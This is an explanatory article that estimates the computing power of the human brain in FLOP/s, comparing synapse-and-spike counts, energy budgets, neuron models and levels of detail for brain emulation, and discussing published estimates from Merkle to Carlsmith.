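# Estimating the Computing Power of the Human Brain and Reverse-Engineering It to Build Human-Level AI

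## The question, the units and the basic facts about the brain

Researchers have tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does. Published answers range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Related research maps the brain's wiring and records its activity, partly in the hope of learning how it works well enough to build a machine with the same abilities. Supporters call this reverse-engineering the brain. An engineer could use the speed estimate to decide how large a machine to buy, and the results of the reverse-engineering to decide what to run on it.

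The inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil made both claims in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005). He said that about 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations a second would provide a "functional equivalent" of all the brain's regions, and that the way to understand the principles of human intelligence was to reverse-engineer the brain. Either claim could be true without the other, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

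Kurzweil called the goal "strong" AI, meaning machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. Philosophers use the term differently. In a 1980 article, the American philosopher John Searle used "Strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands language and has other mental capabilities, and he argued against that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the person passes out answers good enough to convince people outside that someone in the room speaks Chinese. Because the person still understands no Chinese, Searle argued that a computer that merely follows a program doesn't understand it either.

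Even if that argument is right, a machine could still answer every question as well as a human would, so it could be strong AI in Kurzweil's sense and fail Searle's test. "Human-level AI" is the safer term for Kurzweil's meaning, which is AI that matches human intellectual ability across the full range of tasks, whether or not it understands anything.

### How one brain cell signals to another

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The axon splits into branches near its end. Each branch meets another cell at a synapse, where a gap of about 20 nanometres (20 millionths of a millimetre) separates the two.

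Neuron A can signal neuron B if a branch of A's axon ends on one of B's dendrites. Pumps in A's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Signals from other cells raise and lower that voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down A's axon to the synapse, where it opens other channels that let calcium in. The calcium can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that A stores in tiny sacs at the axon's tip. The probability of release at a single site ranges from below 10% to above 90%. The neurotransmitter drifts across the gap and binds to receptors on B, which opens ion channels there and shifts B's voltage slightly. An excitatory synapse moves B closer to firing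 a spike, and an inhibitory one moves it further away.

Modellers often compress the last few steps into a single number, the synaptic weight, which is the expected size and direction of the change in B's voltage when one spike arrives. Suppose, in invented units, that B rests at 0 and fires at 10, and that the synapse from A has a weight of +2. One spike from A takes B to 2. Four more spikes from A, arriving before the effect fades, take B to 10, and B fires. If a spike also arrives at an inhibitory synapse with a weight of −3, B reaches only 7 and does not fire.

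The weights change, depending on the past activity of both cells and on other factors. If A's weight rose to +3, B would fire after four spikes instead of five. Neuroscientists call such changes synaptic plasticity, and they are a large part of how experience alters what a brain does. Neurons also change how readily they respond to their inputs, grow new synapses and lose old ones.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives this account of signalling and regards it as basically settled. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote this long study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drawing on conversations with more than 30 experts. The brain also signals in other ways, including through chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells and through direct electrical connections between neurons. Experts disagree about how much these add to the computing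 power needed.

### How many cells, how many synapses, how much power

The usual count for the human brain is 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells. About 16 billion of the neurons, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

*Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the widely quoted figure of 86 billion neurons to a 2009 study of only four male brains. Roberto Lent's group later used the same counting technique on five female brains and found an average of about 67 billion. Goriely worked out the statistical margins and concluded that the true average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Lent has since defended the higher number in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). The disagreement hardly matters for estimates of computing power, because 99 is only 1.6 times 61 and the other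 inputs are uncertain by factors of ten or more.

Synapses are one of those inputs. They are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates give the average neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives between 8.6 × 10^13 and 8.6 × 10^14, which people round to 10^14 to 10^15. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product to avoid counting each synapse twice, once for each neuron it connects. Halving is correct only if the figure per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, rather than incoming ones alone. Either way, the factor of two is small compared with the tenfold range in the estimates.

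The brain runs on about 20 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* calculates this from an energy need of about 400 kilocalories a day, which is roughly 1.7 million joules over 86,400 seconds. It also puts the brain at about 2% of the body's mass and 20 to 25% of its energy intake. Some estimates are lower, such as the 12 watts used in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*.

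### FLOP, FLOP/s and MIPS

Computers store many numbers in floating-point form, which is like scientific notation: a string of digits multiplied by a base raised to some power. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs each second. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers. Chips can do 16-bit or 8-bit operations faster, so a FLOP/s figure is a little less informative without the precision.

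Older work often measures computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step in a processor's program. It might add two numbers, fetch a number from memory or jump to another part of the program, so there is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s.

The estimates are so large and so uncertain that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^17 is a thousand times 10^14, so the two differ by three orders of magnitude. In this field, two estimates that differ by a factor of three count as agreeing.

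FLOP/s is a rate and FLOP is a total, and confusing them makes a comparison invalid. A computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Describing an AI system requires both kinds of figure. ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith cites, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a single picture, but its training took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. An Nvidia V100 chip running at its full speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s could do that much arithmetic in 28 hours. A chip with a hundredth of the speed would need almost four months to do the same amount.

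A brain estimate in FLOP/s should therefore be compared with the running compute of an AI system, which is the rate it needs to operate once trained. Dividing a training total of, say, 10^25 FLOP by a brain rate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives ten billion seconds, or about 317 years of computing by one such brain. Reading the result as "ten billion brains" is a mistake, because a total divided by a rate gives a time. The spelling makes this mistake easier, since "FLOPS" usually means operations per second while "FLOPs" is often just the plural of "FLOP".

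### What it could mean to match the brain

Carlsmith finds at least four different standards in the phrase "as powerful as a human brain" and notes that people easily slip from one to another.

The broadest question is how many FLOP/s would be enough to do every cognitive task a human brain can do, by any method. A task here is a required relationship between inputs and outputs. Carlsmith's examples include reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour, and reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. The question is not about consciousness, so Searle's objection does not apply. It assumes that a computer can in principle perform all these tasks, which most scientists accept and a few, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, dispute.

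Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what we can learn from the brain about how much computing power human-level AI needs. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge across its river and has one old bridge to learn from. If the old bridge is brick, the builders can count the bricks. If it is steel, they can try to estimate how many bricks would replace a given amount of steel. Say they get 100,000. If the conversion is sound, 100,000 bricks are enough, but the builders don't know whether fewer would do, because they have examined only one bridge and have not worked out the limits of bridge-building.

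A sound estimate of the brain's computing power gives an amount that is enough to do everything a person can, but a computer with less might also manage it if its programs were more efficient than the brain's methods. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks in nearly the most efficient way possible and uses most of its resources to do so, which would leave little room for improvement on those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. If it holds for even one task, the brain's computing power is close to the minimum for a machine that can do everything a person can, since the machine must do that task too.

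A stricter standard requires the machine to do the tasks in the way the brain does them, but it is unclear how much detail the machine must copy. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor, running the video game *Donkey Kong*. A copy that plays "the way the 6502 does it" might have to reproduce every transistor or only the logic gates, and it might or might not be allowed to add numbers with a different circuit. Each choice gives a different number of FLOP/s, and nothing about the chip determines which choice is right. A brain allows even more choices. The figure of 10^43 comes from a rough estimate of what it would take to model the random behaviour of single molecules, which hardly anyone thinks is necessary for intelligence. Extra detail can also inflate a figure far beyond a machine's real capacity. For example, a transistor-by-transistor model of a V100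 would need many more FLOP/s than the 10^14 the chip delivers.

People who want to know when human-level AI will arrive need a different number, the FLOP/s of a system that humans could find by training or engineering. A very efficient program is no use if nobody can discover it. Carlsmith's preferred version is the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to do these tasks will use. Neuroscience alone is not enough to estimate this number, because it also depends on which training methods produce which abilities and how much data they need.

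The last group of meanings treats the brain as if it were a computer with a specification sheet. The number of operations it performs per second depends on what counts as one operation. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, so counting channel events produces a much higher number for the same brain. Carlsmith sees more promise in asking for the fewest FLOP/s that would cover any task the machine could be programmed to do. For a V100, this correctly gives 10^14 FLOP/s. Applying it to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming. Teaching a person by talking presumably does. It is much less clear how far a programmer could adjust the neurons directly before the result was a different device.

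*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that giving a nervous system a speed in FLOP/s may be "a mismeasurement". This is a strong objection to talk of the FLOP/s "equivalent to" the brain, and Carlsmith makes much the same complaint when he asks how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. It is a weaker objection to asking how many FLOP/s are enough, because that question doesn't require the brain to do floating-point arithmetic.

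### Simulation and emulation

Researchers who build models of brains distinguish simulation from emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts definitions that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any internal means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail.

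Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly but would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, so no amount of training on the diary alone could produce an emulation.

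The phrase "at a chosen level of detail" matters in that definition because a model that reproduces which neurons spike and when, but leaves out the chemistry, can be an emulation at the level of spikes. Researchers still have to compare its predictions with a real brain to find out whether it is accurate. A simulation would be enough for human-level AI in the broad sense, and so would a machine that doesn't resemble the brain at all.

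### What a FLOP/s figure leaves out

Carlsmith's estimates of computing power assume that the computer has enough of everything else, but real computers often have too little memory or bandwidth. Memory holds the state of whatever the computer is running, and bandwidth is the rate at which it can move data between memory and processors or from chip to chip. Without enough of both, the arithmetic units sit idle. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a very large brain model, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights, so the program had to regenerate the model's anatomy at every time step.

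Zanichelli and colleagues now name memory and the links between chips, rather than processing speed, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammal brains. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons takes about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip can do the arithmetic fast enough but has at most 288 gigabytes of memory. Holding the model would take at least four to seven chips, which would have to exchange data quickly enough to keep up.

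Carlsmith also says repeatedly that the software may be very hard to create. In machine learning, developers don't write most of it by hand. They train the system by running it over and over, using computing power and data to produce a program they would not have known how to write. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, played about five million games against itself in training. A computer fast enough to run a human-level system could therefore exist for years before anyone had the training compute, the data or the method to create the system.

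## Counting signals at synapses

The commonest way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count the spikes that arrive at its synapses each second and multiply by the arithmetic it takes to imitate one arrival:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per spike through a synapse

A spike through a synapse means one spike arriving at one synapse, so a neuron with 5,000 outgoing synapses produces 5,000 of these events each time it fires. Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 events per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each event, so the whole brain needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of 10 to this 10,000-fold range, and the FLOP per event contributes a factor of 100.

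Carlsmith's calculation is part of the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. He concentrates on signals because a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing what the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The formula covers only the arrival of signals. Modeling how a neuron turns those signals into firing takes additional computing, and the amount depends on how detailed the neuron model has to be.

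### How often neurons fire

Recordings from living brains usually show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Several early estimates assumed an average of 100 or more, and some neurons can exceed 300 in short bursts. Even the recorded rates may be too high, because researchers can find a cell with an electrode more easily if it is firing. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Shoham and colleagues (2005) that more than 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent" cells that rarely fire.

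Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, avoided the problem by working from energy use. The human cortex burns enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules a minute of ATP, the molecule that fuels cells. About half of this ATP powers the ion pumps in cell membranes. The pumps use 1.3 × 10^21 molecules a minute to keep neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 a minute to restore the ion balance after spikes. Each spike requires the pumps to use about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, largely because it sets off currents at thousands of receiving synapses. The remaining ATP is therefore enough for the cortex's 19 billion neurons to average 0.16 spikes per second each, or about one every six seconds.

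The subtraction is the weakest step, because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. Published values for the pumps' share of the energy run from 40% to 60%. The estimated rate falls to 0.02 spikes per second at 40% and rises to 0.30 at 60%. Lennie writes that no single source of uncertainty has a large effect, which is hard to reconcile with the eightfold drop at 40%. The upper limit looks more reliable. When Lennie changed five assumptions at once, all in the direction of more spikes, the rate rose to only 0.94. An average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and at 100 the cortex would need 79 times its normal supply.

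All this concerns the cortex, which has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Some cells elsewhere, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, fire much more often. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, concludes in *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) that cortical neurons probably don't average much more than one spike per second. Its best guess for the whole brain is 0.1 to 2. Carlsmith narrowed this to 0.1 to 1, although experts he spoke to tended to use 1 to 10. If the true average is 10, the top of his range rises from 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

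The formula also requires the rate at which spikes reach synapses, which no one has measured. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* acknowledges that this rate has been too hard to discover and uses the firing rate of neurons instead. The substitution is safe only if neurons with many outgoing synapses fire about as often as neurons with few. If the well-connected neurons fire less often than average, the formula overcounts.

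AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* puts the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow links in a network. This is within Carlsmith's range for events, but it is not an independent check, because it is the same calculation with slightly different inputs: 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses multiplied by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. A count by Martins and colleagues (2012), which Carlsmith also lists, treated different regions and types of neuron separately and came to about 4.3 × 10^15 events per second, four times his upper figure.

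### What it costs to imitate one spike

The lowest estimate is one FLOP per spike. When a spike reaches neuron B, the program adds the synaptic weight to its running total for B's voltage. Some estimates also include multiplying the weight by the spike, but this only multiplies it by 1 or 0, depending on whether there is a spike. Artificial neural networks need both a multiplication and an addition because their units output graded numbers instead of spikes. But such a number is more like a firing rate, which takes several spikes to convey, so the count would still be under two FLOPs per spike.

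Some spikes at real synapses release no neurotransmitter, and a faithful model would have to imitate this too. Christiano expected that to take little computation, since the program would only need to draw a random number from a simple distribution, and many network models omit the randomness. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter was less sure, and told Carlsmith it was an open question whether the brain adjusts this randomness in more complicated ways.

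Timing is a bigger complication. The single addition assumes B's voltage changes instantly, but the ion channels at the synapse open and close over milliseconds, so the gap between two spikes can determine whether B fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed 40 FLOP per spike for 20 milliseconds of this changing conductance (how easily ions flow into the receiving cell). He added one FLOP for the weight and at least 10 for learning, and rounded the sum to "at least 50".

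Carlsmith isn't certain what calculation Sarpeshkar had in mind, but finds it plausible that the timing matters. Two of his experts thought a model could summarise the conductances with little computation or ignore them. For example, if the conductances at all of B's synapses of one type fade at the same rate, a program can add each new arrival to a single fading total for the neuron instead of tracking every synapse separately. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per event covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a safety margin for things he might have missed, but it isn't based on a measurement.

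### How precise the arithmetic must be

How finely a synapse can set its strength matters because low-precision operations are faster. To measure this, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images. Many synapses sit on spines, small knobs on the dendrites, and a bigger spine generally means a stronger synapse. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have received the same spikes and belong to the same receiving cell, so their spines should be the same size if the brain sets strengths precisely.

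In 17 pairs from three animals, the typical variation within a pair was about 8% of the average volume, while the largest knob in the whole sample was 60 times the size of the smallest. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, and telling them apart takes log2(26) ≈ 4.7 bits.

The result describes the strength a synapse settles at, and a single spike conveys much less information. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that releases neurotransmitter on one spike in ten would need 1,306 spikes to average out the randomness to the observed precision. That would take about 22 minutes at one spike per second and more than three and a half hours at 0.1 spikes per second.

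Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block by a different method and got a slightly different result, 24 sizes and 4.1 to 4.59 bits. This supports the earlier figure less than it seems to, because two changes roughly cancelled out. The new analysis put the variation within pairs at 12%, which on its own would leave fewer distinct sizes, but it also used a wider range of volumes, with the largest 163 times the smallest.

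Estimates for other tissue are lower. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, a conference abstract that applies the newer method, reports only 5 sizes, or 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* covers several mammals and reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits, including 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volumes in rat hippocampus.

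Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. It would cover all these measurements, as well as the 6 to 7 bits that the neuroscientist Christof Koch suggested for a neuron's voltage. A standard 32-bit FLOP is therefore more precise than necessary. Lower precision would make each operation smaller but wouldn't change the number of operations.

### Counting arrivals or counting milliseconds

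The formula counts FLOPs at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update, however rarely neurons fire. That is a thousand to ten thousand times the total at one FLOP per arriving spike, because at the firing rates Carlsmith uses, at least 999 of every 1,000 updates would happen when no new spike had arrived.

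Sandberg and Bostrom counted time steps in their estimates for brain emulation, and so did Henry Markram, who works on very detailed brain simulations. A practical simulation can also update synapses less often. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) updated each neuron in their cortical simulation at every step, but updated a synapse only when a spike arrived.

A program can track a fading signal without updating it at every time step. Suppose a spike's effect halves every 10 milliseconds and the next spike arrives after 30. The program can multiply the old effect by one eighth when the new spike arrives, instead of updating it every millisecond. This shortcut fails if the synapse also responds during those 30 milliseconds to other influences, such as nearby chemicals or the receiving cell's voltage, in ways that no simple rule can predict.

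Carlsmith counts the signals that arrive at synapses, and treats the wasted updates as an engineering problem rather than a fact about the brain. That seems right for estimating how much computing is enough in principle. The higher figure may be closer to what someone renting chips would pay for, because much current hardware does as much work to multiply by zero as by any other number.

### Why the older estimates seem to agree

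The computer scientist Ralph Merkle published a version of this calculation in 1989 (*Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*), alongside a separate estimate based on energy use, and Bostrom published another in 1998 (*How Long Before Superintelligence?*). Carlsmith collects others by the chip designer Carver Mead, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, Kurzweil, Sarpeshkar and the physicist Max Tegmark.

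| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Count for each spike | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10^16 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 "complex operation" | 10^16 as published; the inputs give 10^17 |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1 bit, with 64 bits to a FLOP | about 10^12 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits, with 1 operation per bit | about 10^17 |
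| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 (upper bound) | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 calculations | about 10^19 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 (lower bound) | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | at least 50 FLOP | 6 × 10^16 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10^15 |

Merkle, Mead, Tegmark and, in his 1999 estimate, Kurzweil all counted one operation per spike, and their published estimates lie within a factor of 20 of each other. The estimates differ only because they use different synapse counts and firing rates, and because Mead made a multiplication error. All four assume that one operation is enough, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and if the assumption is wrong, so are all four estimates.

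The firing rates of 100 and 200 per second look indefensible given Lennie's energy budget. Kurzweil based his 2005 figure on the five milliseconds he allowed for a connection to reset, which gives the maximum rate at which a synapse could carry signals rather than the actual rate. Bostrom matched his 100 spikes per second to a simulation with steps of 10 milliseconds. Both methods are closer to counting time steps than spikes. At one spike per second, Bostrom's estimate falls to 2.5 × 10^15 and Kurzweil's 1999 estimate to 10^14. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that his inputs were probably too high.

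Some of the spread comes only from different counting conventions. Freitas and Bostrom both started from bits, but Freitas counted 64 bits as one FLOP, while Bostrom counted each bit as one operation and assigned five bits to every spike. For the same brain, Bostrom's method would give an estimate 320 times larger.

Only Sarpeshkar's estimate and Kurzweil's later one differ from the others in their biological assumptions. Sarpeshkar included computation for conductance and learning. Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per spike for complicated dendritic interactions, as an upper bound for a simulation faithful enough to reproduce someone's personality. His result is a thousand times the 10^16 he gave Forbes the same year for a "functional equivalent".

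### The cost of learning

Nothing described so far lets the synaptic weights change. A machine with fixed weights would struggle to learn a new skill over weeks of practice, which a brain can do.

Some of the changes are so rare that they add little to the computing power needed. Zuo and colleagues (2005) found that 3% to 5% of the spines in parts of an adult mouse's cortex turned over in two weeks. If 5% of 10^15 human synapses turned over every two weeks, there would be about 40 million changes per second. Using a million FLOP for each change would require only 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

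Existing synapses change strength much more often. The classic models of this, called Hebbian rules, compute the change from the recent activity of the two cells, sometimes with a reward signal. Carlsmith estimates that these rules take roughly 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador expected the general outline of such rules to be correct.

Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent instead. The program runs the network forwards to get an answer, measures the error, then works backwards to find how each weight should change to reduce it. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one, so a network that learns this way needs about twice as much as one with fixed weights. Three of Carlsmith's experts favoured a figure in this region, although researchers still argue over whether the brain does anything like gradient descent. More elaborate versions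 also track how the slope of the error changes, and the computation they need rises steeply with the size of the network. Christiano thought it very implausible that the brain uses them. Making random changes and keeping the ones that bring reward takes less computation, but Blake Richards, who works on learning in brains and machines, thought people learn from too little data for the brain to learn this way.

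A network with a single weight per synapse also can't learn quickly without overwriting old memories, because quick learning requires weights that change easily. Benna and Fusi (2016) proposed giving each synapse several linked variables, some fast and some slow, so that a new memory is stored at once in the fast ones and gradually transferred to the slower ones. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as one variable per synapse. Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) added 30 variables to each synapse in an artificial network, which then took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

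Carlsmith also uses energy to estimate how much computation learning adds. He reads Lennie as showing that ordinary signalling takes more than half of the cortex's energy, leaving less than half for learning and everything else, and so suggests that including learning would less than double the computation needed. He seems to have counted one item twice. In Lennie's breakdown, resting voltages in neurons take 28% and spikes 13%, or 41% together, so the same reasoning would give a limit of about 2.4 times the computation for signalling alone. This correction matters less than the argument's premise that processes using little energy also take little arithmetic to imitate, which Carlsmith himself doubts for detailed biological models.

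He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same as for the signal itself, so the overall range stays at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to the nearest power of ten. He also calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may tune its ion channels as well as its synapses, and there are far more channels than synapses. If modeling learning requires an update every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, even 10 FLOP per update would come to between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP/s.

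## How much biological detail a model of the brain needs

Counting spikes at synapses is a sensible way to estimate the brain's computing power only if a model of the brain can leave out nearly everything else that happens in it. A model that also followed ion channels or proteins would need far more computing, and nobody knows for certain how much detail can safely be left out. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes eleven levels of detail and, for eight of them, estimates the FLOP/s needed to run a model of a human brain at normal speed. A "compartment" in its list is a stretch of neuron short enough to have a single voltage.

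| Level | What the model tracks | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell populations | average activity of 10^8 groups of neurons, with 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | voltages, currents and ion channels in 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 100 small molecules in each of 10^16 compartments | 10,000 | 10^25 |
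| Proteome | 1,000 proteins and other molecules in each compartment | 10,000 | 10^26 |
| Protein complexes | 10 states for each protein | 10,000 | 10^27 |
| Location of complexes | 100 states or places for each protein | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The computing power required grows by 28 orders of magnitude from the first row to the last. Twelve of these come from the number of things to track, and three from the arithmetic each one requires. The other 13 come from more frequent updates, because molecules move so fast that the model has to update them 10^15 times a second instead of 100.

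The estimates in the middle rows are rougher than they look. The inputs for the spiking network multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom seem to have counted a full millisecond's operations for every tenth of a millisecond, so 10^21 would be nearer. Their appendix gives 1.2 × 10^18 for much the same model, apparently because they read operations per millisecond as operations per second. Correcting this brings the appendix's figure to about 10^21 as well.

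A modeller can stop at a given level of detail if the details below it don't affect what happens above it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, so an engineer can predict what a program will do without following the current through each transistor. Turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies alter the large ones. The evidence about brains is mixed. Houweling and Brecht (2008) found that stimulating individual neurons can influence an animal's decisions about what it senses. When Izhikevich and Edelman added one spike to a large simulated network, its firing pattern changed completely within half a second. Carlsmith thinks the simulation result may count against the need for detail. Real brains keep working even though random disturbances constantly shift the timing of their spikes, so the exact timing of a single spike probably matters little in most places.

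Sandberg and Bostrom's report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where they took an informal poll on which level of detail would be enough to emulate a brain. Most people chose something between the spiking network and the metabolome, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might have to include protein complexes or their locations. The participants were a small group who already took brain emulation seriously, including Merkle and Freitas, whose own estimates are far lower. The poll was also about emulating a brain, possibly a particular person's, and a machine that only has to do what people can do might need less detail.

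### What makes a neuron fire

After estimating the computation needed for signals arriving at synapses, Carlsmith separately estimates the computation needed to turn those signals into new spikes. It isn't safe to ignore this second part. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but most neuron models recalculate the cell's state at least a hundred times a second and often thousands of times, while he counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less. The higher rate of calculation roughly offsets the smaller number of neurons.

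The models vary greatly in how much computation they need. The last column shows how many typical features of real neurons' firing each model can reproduce, according to a 2004 review by Izhikevich.

| Model | FLOP per update | Time between updates | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons | Firing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 | not scored |
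| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 1 ms | 5,000 | 5 × 10^14 | 3 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 | 21 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 | 19 |

The threshold unit, used in artificial neural networks, adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is above zero. An integrate-and-fire model keeps a running voltage and fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, treats the cell membrane as an electrical circuit in which ion channels are resistors that change with the voltage. Calculating one spike with it originally took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. Izhikevich's model reduces equations of this type to two, which preserve the pattern of firing but leave out the biophysics.

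His model takes about a hundredth as much computation as Hodgkin-Huxley and scores slightly higher. The scores are somewhat suspect, because he was rating his own model and left some boxes blank for other models when he couldn't find the right settings in a reasonable time. Still, reproducing most of the behaviour with so much less computation suggests that a lot of the Hodgkin-Huxley arithmetic is redundant.

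Simple models also do fairly well at predicting spikes. Brette and Gerstner (2005) used one to predict 96% of the spikes of a more detailed model to within two milliseconds. Real neurons respond a little differently each time, so some of their spikes can't be predicted. For pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons of the cortex) in a dish, Naud and Gerstner (2012) reported that simplified models predicted 60% to 82% of the spikes that could be. But the experimenters in the dish studies injected current straight into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, where any complicated processing would probably occur.

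A score like 80% is also hard to interpret. Carlsmith compares a model with such a score to one that predicts the volume and turn-taking of a conversation but can't produce a meaningful sentence.

He considers the Hodgkin-Huxley model more detailed than necessary, and uses its 10^17 FLOP/s as his upper figure for firing and the threshold unit's 10^13 as the lower one. Both figures depend on how often the model has to run. Sarpeshkar counted the 1,200 FLOP for a millisecond of Hodgkin-Huxley only when a neuron fires. At one spike per second, this would reduce the total to about 10^14 FLOP/s. But Hansel and colleagues (1998) found that networks of integrate-and-fire neurons may need extremely short time steps to synchronise correctly. With steps of a thousandth of a millisecond, even that simple model would need 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

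### Computation in the dendrites

All the models in the table treat dendrites as plain wires, but real dendrites have their own ion channels and can produce local spikes. Two signals that arrive together on one branch may therefore have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded from dendrites in living animals and found five to ten times as many spikes there as in the cell bodies.

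*Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of this research, describes dendrites that can compute "exclusive or", meaning they respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A unit that adds its inputs and applies a threshold can't do this, because if either input alone passes the threshold, both together will too. Certain calcium channels make it possible because the dendrite's local spikes are largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger them, and shrink as the input gets stronger.

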